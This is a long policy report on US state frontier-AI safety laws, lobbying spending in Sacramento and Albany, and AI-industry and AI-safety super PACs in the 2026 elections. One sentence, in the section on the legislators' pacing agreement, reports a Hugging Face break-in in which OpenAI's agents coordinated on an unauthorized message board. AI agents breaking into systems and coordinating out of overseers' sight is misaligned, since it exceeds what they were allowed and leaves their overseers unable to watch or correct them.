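Encode was restrained in its public response to OpenAI. Calvin kept quiet for about two months because, he told Goldman, he did not want the fight with OpenAI to distract from the merits of SB 53. After he spoke out, Revanur published a statement saying that OpenAI's behavior fell well below the standards it should hold itself to, but also that it was reasonable for the company to worry about collusion and that critics singled OpenAI out too often.

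Her interviewer at 80,000 Hours thought this looked like appeasement. Revanur replied that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in Sacramento, Springfield, Albany and Washington every time it worked on a bill, and wanted to be able to talk to them. She thought OpenAI's later support for audits in Illinois had partly vindicated her, and said relations had "improved quite a bit". The statement still had a drawback, because it conceded that OpenAI's main reason for the subpoenas had been reasonable.

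Encode continued to criticize OpenAI. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could act on their own for long periods, and that this one could not. It also said it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitutes. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin publicly rejected this explanation and accused OpenAI of failing to follow its plan.

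The episode shows how SB 53 helps outside groups by giving them a published promise to compare with a company's conduct. This approach is limited because the company wrote the promise and can argue about what it meant.

### Why the companies changed their minds

OpenAI fought SB 1047 in 2024, took no formal position on SB 53 in 2025 and supported the Illinois law, which includes audits, in 2026. Revanur attributes this shift to employees who learned about OpenAI's lobbying and objected, outside critics who kept up the pressure while remaining willing to talk, and the company's realization that fighting all regulation was not working. She did not claim that Encode's relationship with OpenAI had caused it. Her explanations are an outsider's guesses about the company's motives, although employees' public reaction to the subpoenas supports the first.

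Encode's choice of bills also made it easier to get the companies' support. Revanur said its most effective method was to take something a few laboratories already do voluntarily and make it law for all of them. A company that already publishes a safety plan loses little from such a law and no longer has to worry that a rival will save money by not having one. Revanur also said that even the word "liability" had become politically toxic, and that SB 1047 might have been too aggressive too soon. Companies endorsed later bills partly because the groups had mostly stopped asking for what companies fought hardest.

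Companies' wish for a single, light standard explains much of the rest of their behavior. Until California passed SB 53, they could hope that no state would regulate frontier models. Afterward, they could avoid conflicting rules by supporting similar bills in other states. That wish does not explain why OpenAI supported audits, which neither California nor New York required. Political pressure probably mattered there, though the concession was smaller because Illinois lets companies choose their own auditors.

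Both explanations are probably right, because the advocates' success gave the companies a reason to support a single standard. Revanur wants to use the state laws as leverage for a stronger federal law, while the companies want a federal law partly to replace the state ones. Advocates and companies can work together on a particular bill while disagreeing about what should follow it.

### Do the rules favor Anthropic and other established companies?

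OpenAI's suspicions went beyond Musk. According to The Decoder, its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding and asked whether their backers held shares worth billions of dollars in OpenAI's competitors. An advocate quoted in the same article said OpenAI found it hard to believe that the groups were people "who just, like, actually care about this".

O'Leary's question applies to Anthropic at least as much as to xAI. Jaan Tallinn, who largely finances one of Encode's named funders, led the 2021 investment in Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part. Moskovitz's foundation once employed the chief executive of the Secure AI Project, which does not disclose its donors. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, supported audits in Illinois and already published the kind of safety plan the laws require.

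These facts show that some donors with a stake in Anthropic also care about AI safety, not that Anthropic directs the groups. Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies. The groups have repeatedly wanted stronger laws than Anthropic did. In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to weaken SB 1047's enforcement before it said anything good about the bill, and its federal draft of October 2026 would override some state laws, including in California. Revanur says she will accept a federal law only if it is stronger than what the states already have.

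A related criticism is that regulation protects established companies from start-ups, because large firms can more easily afford lawyers and safety staff. During the fight over New York's RAISE Act, Encode responded by pointing to the bill's spending threshold and arguing that start-ups benefit when they can trust the models they build their products on. Few start-ups have much to fear from the enacted laws because of their revenue threshold.

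The laws may matter more for competition among the largest companies. Encode said in 2025 that SB 53 would "level the playing field" by making voluntary commitments compulsory, which in practice raises costs for developers that have done less safety work. That helps Anthropic against a less careful rival. Whether this is unfair depends on whether a company should gain an advantage by skipping safety work, and the groups exist largely because they think it should not.

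### The legislators' call for a pacing agreement

On September 3, 2026, Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes, Daniel Didech, Mary Edly-Allen and Scott Wiener, the legislators who carried the three state laws, called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which none of those laws requires. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the AI companies negotiate the framework together and that independent bodies verify compliance. Development would slow until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" progress on capabilities.

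The legislators were reacting to new reports on the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) also cited GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The five legislators wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that a pact should supplement legislation, not replace it.

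The proposal leaves the hardest details to the companies. It does not define how to compare safety progress with capabilities progress, or what should happen to a lab that breaks the agreement or refuses to join. Competitors that agree to slow their work could also face antitrust suits, a risk the statement does not discuss.

Neither the statement nor the press release mentions Encode, the Secure AI Project or any other advocacy group. Encode and the Secure AI Project have worked with some of the five legislators and may have advised them, but there is no evidence of such advice. The proposal would suit Encode's usual method, since a pacing agreement that several laboratories had already accepted would be much easier to write into law.

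## How does their lobbying spending compare with the tech industry's in Sacramento and Albany?

California and New York both require organizations that pay for lobbying to report what they spend. The largest technology companies have reported spending millions of dollars a year in Sacramento. No lobbying total was found in either state for Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or Economic Security California Action, although the Washington Examiner found one for Nebraska. The closest substitutes are the groups' tax returns and their allies' spending.

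### What the filings include

In California, organizations that employ lobbyists report their total lobbying spending to the Secretary of State every quarter. They list the bills they worked on, but they do not have to report how much they spent on each one (CalMatters, 2024) or name the officials their lobbyists met (CalMatters, 2025).

The total covers more than lobbyists' pay. The FPPC, the state commission that interprets these rules, says a lobbyist employer must report all "other payments to influence" the government unless an exception applies. These can include advertising, which made up most of Google's total in the summer of 2024. But groups must report only above a threshold, so a small group whose own staff talk to legislators may not appear in the records.

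Journalists add up these records in two ways. CalMatters uses the employers' reports, which came to a record $540 million for 2024 but can count the same money twice. For example, Google reported the $7 million it paid CCIA that year, and CCIA reported the same money again when it spent it. Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms exceeded $91 million in Q3* uses the lobbying firms' reports, which avoid that problem but leave out the wages and expenses of in-house lobbyists.

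In New York, clients report to the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government and name the bills on which they lobbied, which makes it easier to connect a company with a bill. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported, for example, that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. But a client that names several bills does not reveal how much it spent on each.

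Lobbying totals in both states can miss polls, research and some advertising. Transformer had to look at advertising records to find out what the American Innovators Network spent on online ads in New York, and the social network X publishes no spending figures. The totals also miss some of the safety groups' costs, such as the polls that Encode and its partners commission.

California companies can also give money to nonprofits at an official's request, which CalMatters counts separately from lobbying. *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), a CalMatters analysis republished by Piedmont Exedra, reports that Meta made 34 of these "behested payments" in 2025, worth $1,245,000, some of them at Governor Newsom's request. Google made one, for $10,000, in June 2025 at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, who was carrying SB 53 at the time. Newsom's spokesperson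 denied that such gifts influence state decisions, and Google's was too small to be good evidence that they do.

### Sacramento

The 2025 figures for trade groups come mostly from *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), which reviewed filings for the first half of the year. The 2024 figure for Meta comes from LAist, a Los Angeles public broadcaster. Amounts cover the full year unless the table gives a shorter period.

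| Organization | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors of frontier bills** | | | |
| Encode | No figure found | No figure found | |
| Secure AI Project | Nothing | No figure found | Tax return |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $501,237 to outside lobbyists, state and federal together | No figure found | Tax return |
| Economic Security California Action | $40,000 to outside lobbyists, paid by its national affiliate for all its work | No figure found | Tax return |
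| **Allies and other supporters of regulation** | | | |
| Service workers' union SEIU | Nearly $3.4 million | No figure found | CalMatters |
| TechEquity | No figure found | Nearly $200,000 | Piedmont Exedra |
| Common Sense Media | No figure found | Over $94,000, January–June | Lima-Strong |
| Tech Oversight California | No figure found | $1,500, January–June | Lima-Strong |
| **Companies** | | | |
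| Google | Over $10.7 million, July–September | Over $3.5 million | CalMatters; Piedmont Exedra |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000, July–September | At least $4.6 million | LAist; Piedmont Exedra |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No figure found | $300,000 | Piedmont Exedra |
| Anthropic | None reported | Over $200,000 | Piedmont Exedra |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | Over $155,000 | Piedmont Exedra |
| **Trade groups** | | | |
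| CCIA | Nearly $7.4 million, including Google's $7 million | $60,000, January–June | CalMatters; Lima-Strong |
| TechNet | No figure found | Nearly $200,000, January–June | Lima-Strong |
| Chamber of Progress | No figure found | Nearly $200,000, January–June | Lima-Strong |
| American Innovators Network | No figure found | $40,000, January–June | Lima-Strong |
| California Chamber of Commerce | No figure found | No figure found | |

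The table omits 2026 because no Sacramento figures for that year were found for any of these organizations. Capitol Weekly's *Special interests spent nearly $530 million on lobbying firms this cycle* runs through mid-2026, but it covers every industry and the whole two-year session.

Meta's total for 2025 is hard to reconcile with a syndicated story on ArcaMax, which appears to say that the company spent only $219,800 on lobbying in the first six months. If both figures are right and cover the same kinds of spending, Meta spent about $4.4 million in the second half, twenty times as much. A jump like that is possible, since Google's spending rose even more steeply in the summer of 2024. The smaller figure may also leave out advertising and other payments.

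The companies' totals cover a wide range of issues. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invests in cryptocurrency as well as AI. *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu, 2025) reports that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, and that one of their biggest successes was stopping bills on data centers' energy use. San Francisco Public Press writes that Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence SB 53, but CalMatters gives about the same figure for all the company's California lobbying that year.

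Anthropic reported no lobbying expenses in California for 2024, but it still won changes to SB 1047 that year. When legislators want to hear from a company, it can make its case by letter at almost no cost.

### Working out a ratio for SB 1047

SB 1047 allows the best comparison, because the Action Fund's tax return shows what it paid lobbyists in 2024 and CalMatters traced where most of Google's money went. The simplest calculation makes Google's advantage look enormous, and one correction removes most of it:

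1. Google spent an average of about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of 2024, according to LAist, and $10.7 million from July to September. That comes to about $11.2 million in nine months.
2. The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237 over the whole year. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a ratio of about 22 to 1.
3. Google gave $9.75 million of its summer spending to CCIA and the California Taxpayers Association. The two groups spent $9.7 million on media consultants and ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism. Without that money, Google's total is about $1.5 million, and the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

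The remaining $1.5 million is closer to what Google spent on ordinary lobbying, but not all of it went toward SB 1047. KQED reported that Google also lobbied that year against a bill on discriminatory AI. If Google used a third of the $1.5 million against SB 1047, and the Action Fund used its entire half million for the bill, the two spent the same amount. Outsiders can't check either share. The Action Fund's figure includes federal lobbying, which overstates its effort in Sacramento. But it excludes the group's own staff and nearly $480,000 in legal fees, some of which probably went toward the bill.

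Google was also only one of the bill's opponents. With OpenAI's $140,000 and Meta's $366,000 for the summer, the three companies spent almost $2 million. With Economic Security Project Action's $40,000, the sponsors spent about $541,000, which makes the ratio a little under 4 to 1. These totals leave out Encode on the sponsors' side and Andreessen Horowitz, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce on the other. The missing opponents probably spent more than Encode, so the industry's advantage in spending on lobbyists may have been larger than 4 to 1, but there is no good evidence that it was anywhere near 22 to 1.

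Counting every ally's total lobbying spending would be just as misleading. SEIU, which supported SB 1047, spent nearly $3.4 million on lobbying in 2024. Including all of it would put the bill's supporters ahead of the three companies by about 2 to 1. But SEIU took positions on hundreds of bills, and SB 1047 was not its main concern.

### The figures for 2025

The filings Lima-Strong cites cover groups that lobbied on the same two bills about AI companions, AB 1064 and SB 243. In the first half of 2025, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, CCIA and the American Innovators Network spent almost $500,000 in total, about five times as much as Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California, which spent about $95,500.

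Including advertising would raise the ratio slightly, to about 6 to 1 if none of this money was already in the filings. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital advertisements about California politics, and TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on advertisements against AB 1064. However, the advertisements ran mostly after the period the filings cover, and most of the network's were about other bills or AI regulation in general.

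This ratio is a poor measure of lobbying on SB 53. Wiener added the bill's frontier model rules in July 2025, after the six-month filing period ended, so the totals can include almost no lobbying on those rules. Lima-Strong expected the next quarter's figures to be higher because lobbying was probably at its peak then.

The companies' full-year totals cover that period, but it isn't clear which side of SB 53 to count them on. Any part of Anthropic's $200,000 that went to the bill counts on the sponsors' side, at least by the final weeks. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not listed as opponents, so their money might have paid for meetings about amendments, work on other bills, or both. But Google helps fund the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53. A company can therefore contribute to the opposition without taking a public position, and its own total does not show how much of its dues went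 to that bill.

### Albany

The New York spending figures found for this report cover only one organization, the American Innovators Network, and none are for 2026. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed the network's campaign, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

| Organization | Spending in Albany, 2025 | Other evidence | Source |
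|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | Over $250,000 in lobbying contracts by early October; over $100,000 in digital advertising from June | Campaigned for a veto of the RAISE Act | Transformer |
| Google and Meta | No figure found | Concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act | Bloomberg Government |
| Anthropic | No figure found | First registered to lobby in July 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
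| Andreessen Horowitz | No separate figure found | Backed the American Innovators Network | Bloomberg Tax |
| OpenAI, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the state chamber of commerce | No figure found | | |
| Encode, Secure AI Project and Center for AI Safety Action Fund | No figure found | | |
| Tech Oversight Project | No figure found | | |

In June 2025, Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* relayed a report that the network planned to spend "north of six figures" against AI bills in New York. By October it had done so. It spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, which got more than 6 million views, and between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, which got about 2 million. With the lobbying contracts, the total is more than $350,000. Transformer's total was "at least $300,000", perhaps because some of the contracts covered advertising.

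Senator Andrew Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since companies tried to stop his social media bill two years earlier. He had an interest in describing his opponents as powerful, but the contracts and advertising records support the general point. Calculating a ratio for Albany would require a spending figure for Encode or another supporter of the bill. Anthropic's spending would be hard to assign to either side. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained in June that the RAISE Act posed a risk to smaller companies and that some of its definitions were too broad or unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that the company registered in New York the following month.

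### Does the better-funded side win?

California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both passed their legislatures despite industry opposition. More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed SB 1047, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, and a Senate tally showed opponents outnumbering supporters by more than 3 to 1. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, thought venture capital firms had mobilized the companies in their networks, making the opposition look much broader than it was. In New York, 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received supported the original RAISE Act, according to San Francisco Public Press. After failing to stop the bill in the legislature, the American Innovators Network and NetChoice turned to Governor Hochul, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With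 NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported.

The industry did better with governors and in late negotiations over the text. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act became milder before they took effect. San Francisco Public Press attributes the weaker texts to a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign on both coasts. Its evidence includes the similarity of the two laws, whose shared provisions are about 95% the same, and Gounardes's recollection of "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the final talks.

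This shows that companies wanted the changes and got many of them, but not that their spending caused them. Gounardes also said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach, and she had her own reasons to prefer it. The evidence is stronger in California, where the Assembly committee's staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed SB 53 to meet his opponents' concerns. But Wiener did not answer the newspaper's request for records of his contacts with industry, and legislative officials refused to release them, so it is still unclear which companies asked for which changes.

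Experience with other bills suggests that well-placed lobbyists matter at least as much as the total a company spends. In 2024 Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill to fine social media companies for harming children won unanimous votes until it reached the Senate Appropriations Committee, where Meta, Snap and trade groups opposed it. The committee's amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations, and Lowenthal shelved the bill. He told Pluribus News that the industry was confident in its relationships at "very specific pain points." Meta reported spending a small fraction of what Google did that summer.

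CalMatters compared organizations' public positions with the results of bills in the 2023–2024 session and found that corporate lobbying succeeded about 60% of the time. SEIU and the California Teachers Association, the only labor groups that spent over $1 million in 2024, succeeded nearly 70% of the time. So higher spending did not guarantee a better record. Google spent more than three times as much on lobbying as SEIU that year.

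However, this measure works badly for frontier bills. It counts a supporter as successful if the legislature passes a bill, even if the governor vetoes it, and an opponent as successful only if the bill fails in the legislature. SB 1047 therefore counts as a victory for Encode and a defeat for Google, although CalMatters itself says Google got its way. SB 53 would count as a complete victory for its sponsors, even though they gave up audits and penalties.

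Success rates also do not show what would have happened with less spending. Companies spend most when a bill is dangerous to them and likely to pass. Google reported more lobbying in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined because it faced several such bills at once. If heavy spending often goes toward fighting bills that are already close to passing, the industry will lose some expensive fights even if its lobbying is effective. Sean McMorris of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government, told CalMatters that companies are "still, to some degree, buying influence" even when they lose. The milder text of SB 53 fits his description, though the filings do not show how much of the difference resulted from the spending.

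## What part do election donations and super PACs play?

The sponsors of the frontier bills have put very little of their own money into elections. The clearest case is Encode's $10,000 for the campaign of Utah legislator Doug Fiefia. The large sums come from two networks that other donors fund. Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state ones, and Public First backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Together they spent well over $100 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

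### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and other technology investors launched the super PAC network Leading the Future in August 2025. Its lead super PAC collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. The network mainly seeks a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the group's money.

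The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money raised by its affiliated super PACs and nonprofits (NOTUS, 2026). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the lead committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed only $50.3 million. Some of the difference may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit, and some may have been pledges. The committee's next filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (Leading the Future, 2026), lists another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz in February and $51.1 million in hand at the end of March.

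More than nine-tenths of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed counts for the whole cycle came from two sources. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million in two payments, which the committee attributes equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Smaller donors include the AI search company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway, whom Scott Alexander blamed for the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, and the Brockmans give as private individuals.

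The network copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Andreessen Horowitz is a major funder of both. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt, advised Fairshake. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Qureshi that Chris Lehane, who heads OpenAI's global affairs team, helped set Fairshake up.

Fairshake's best-known success came in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. His defeat showed other politicians that they could lose their seats if they opposed the crypto industry. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, Leading the Future tried to send the same message by opposing Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. He is the only candidate the network has spent money to defeat. Bores told AP that the companies wanted to make an example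 of him to deter regulation.

### Public First and its donors

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded it. On June 30, 2026, a week after Bores lost his primary, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group's organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending.

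Anthropic is the group's largest known donor. It gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, but Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use either gift to influence any candidate's election. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the company's share at half of the group's announced total of $80 million. The group announced that total three weeks before the second gift, so the true share is probably no more than two-fifths.

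The restriction on Anthropic's money matters less than it seems. Public First Action can pay for public education with Anthropic's gifts and use other donors' money for campaign advertisements. A 501(c)(4) also cannot legally make elections its main activity, so spending more on education gives it more legal room to campaign. NDTV Profit names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a funder of Public First Action. Anthropic's employees have a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates.

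In April, Anthropic was the only donor Public First Action had disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action's backers complain that the industry hides its aims, which makes their own secrecy awkward. Transformer criticized both sides in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, noting that Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on elections, had given through a technically separate company.

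Public First's ties to the bills' sponsors are mostly personal and political. Carson's other group campaigned alongside Encode against the federal moratorium, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, publicly defended Bores's campaign. There is no public sign of donations between Public First and the four sponsors. Public First Action and the Secure AI Project could still share donors, since neither discloses them.

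### Alex Bores in Manhattan

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, which covers much of Manhattan and where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win. Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir and taken donations from its employees, although one of the network's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Bores had left the company after it agreed to help the first Trump administration with immigration enforcement.

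The main outside spending, from FEC data that Citation Needed and Transformer compiled, was as follows:

| Committee | Position | Amount | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | Over $13 million | Public First |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety |
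| A super PAC for Micah Lasher | For Lasher | $10 million | Former mayor Michael Bloomberg |

Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign. AI groups on his side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. Bloomberg's money, which has no known connection to AI, made the two sides almost even, at about $18 million and $19 million.

On June 23 Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to about 34% for Bores, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time*. Jack Schlossberg came third with 10.8%.

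Neither AI network could claim much of a victory. The industry had kept the RAISE Act's author out of Congress but helped elect Lasher, who had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Vlasto responded with a general statement of Leading the Future's goals.

Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that the network's silence about Bores's defeat was revealing. "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed the RAISE Act, thought Public First had failed too. He told Rogelberg (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged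 a $27 million proxy war*, 2026) that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

Some evidence supports Calvin's account. In November, the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning, and by the day before the vote his odds had risen to 31%. An independent poll in April showed him nine points behind, and polls in May showed a gap of four points or less. Press coverage of the attacks gave him a national profile that few state legislators have.

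But little-known candidates often gain support during a campaign, and most of the money for Bores arrived late, so it is unclear from the polls how much he gained from the backlash and how much from his own advertising. Lasher was also the favorite throughout. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had been his mentor, and Hochul, his former employer, also endorsed him. Bores might have lost by a similar margin if neither AI network had spent anything. The backlash more clearly affected donors, since Leading the Future's attacks helped bring in the $19 million that supported him.

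### Scott Wiener and other state legislators

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. With half the votes counted in the June primary, he led Connie Chan, a city supervisor, 41% to 28%, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Scott Wiener, ‘lefty Jew’ who said Israel committed genocide, advances* (2026). He beat her in November by about 55% to 44%, according to an incomplete count in KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

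Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Leading the Future spent nothing to defeat Wiener, although his bills started the movement it opposes. Perhaps it did not want to attack a likely winner, since a failed attack would have encouraged other legislators.

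Wiener's victory is weak evidence about the influence of AI money. He had a long record on housing and gay and transgender rights, and Chan had Pelosi's endorsement but little money in the primary. The third main candidate, Saikat Chakrabarti, spent $9.2 million to Wiener's $3.9 million in that round and finished with about 15% of the vote, according to the conservative Blaze Media's *The man who propelled Ocasio-Cortez into Congress fails SPECTACULARLY* (2026).

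The White House had helped to stop Fiefia's Utah bill, but he won his June contest for the state Senate after campaigning against the influence of AI super PACs and technology billionaires. Utah's Republican voters evidently did not reject him for defying the administration. The FEC does not track spending in state races, so its records cannot show whether an AI group spent money against him.

Public First also helped elect Manny Rutinel, a state legislator, to the US House. NDTV Profit calls him an architect of Colorado's AI law, the discrimination act that President Trump had criticized.

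### Does election money backfire?

Revanur says about 90% of Fairshake's candidates won in 2024, but she thinks Leading the Future has misunderstood why. In her view, money can change an election if it amplifies something the public already wants or concerns an issue that voters ignore. Few people vote based on cryptocurrency policy, so a politician threatened with millions of dollars in attack advertisements has every reason to give in. She thinks AI is different because the public already distrusts it and wants more regulation, so spending against regulation draws attention to an argument that the industry is losing.

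She made this argument in late May 2026, before Bores's primary and the general election, so later results are a fair test of it.

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's. When NDTV Profit published its tally, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. It lost most of its competitive races, according to a WIRED report summarized in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network's second-largest expense, after the Bores race, was $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

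Primaries are a better test because national swings between the parties matter less in them. The network did well in the spring primaries, spending more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic House primary in Illinois and $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans who won or reached runoffs, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. These results fit part of Revanur's theory, because the network was quietly supporting candidates rather than openly punishing one for regulating AI. They also show that money from an unpopular industry can still help the candidates it supports.

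The best evidence of a backlash comes from the donors. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Conway said in October that he would not give again. The two AI networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis reported by HR NEWS. The Intercept attributed this retreat to public hostility toward AI and data centers. Another reason was that Leading the Future thought its money did more in primaries, where fewer voters know the candidates.

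The general election results are harder to attribute to AI. Democrats won across the country, and most of the prominent losing candidates backed by the industry were Republicans. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, although they favored safeguards. The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake spent $166 million in 2026, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026) reports that it lost even more heavily than the AI groups. If voters still ignore cryptocurrency as an issue, Revanur's theory implies that Fairshake should have kept winning. A swing against Republicans explains both industries' losses more simply. It also returned Sherrod Brown to office, whose earlier defeat was Fairshake's most famous win.

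Her theory also assumes that voters care about AI. In June they did not seem to care much. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th among 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than that of any other, Rogelberg reports. In November, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their choice. The polls are not directly comparable. The second also asked about data centers, which people may oppose for their effect on electricity bills, and voters readily say that an issue matters when asked about it. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) called AI "maybe the fourth or fifth biggest driver" of the vote, which seems a reasonable guess.

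California's legislative races are the strongest evidence against the idea that technology money backfires. Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million there and won most of the races they entered, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). At least nine business-backed Democrats will join the legislature. In one Los Angeles and Orange County district, interest groups including Meta, Google and Airbnb spent $9.2 million in the primary to help Mark Pulido and attack Ada Briceño, a labor leader whose own polling had shown her well ahead. Pulido advanced and she did not. Larsen, who had paid for advertisements supporting Bores in New York, was a main funder of the California effort, so donors cannot be sorted simply into supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

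Revanur could reply that she expects money to work in state legislative races because few people follow them. Two of the largest committees also said they were not campaigning on any particular issue. That reply would be consistent with her theory, but it would be bad for Encode, because its most important bills have passed in California's legislature. Meta's own super PAC spent $2.6 million on five Democrats and openly sought members receptive to "AI innovation."

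Kovacevich thinks the spending was partly meant to warn other politicians that they would become targets if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input. It did not stop Illinois legislators from passing SB 315 while Think Big was still running advertisements against Bores. The governor signed the bill 13 days after Bores lost.

The money did not reliably buy loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails after he won. But a legislator frightened by what happened to Bores may decide not to introduce a bill, and no vote or filing would record that decision.
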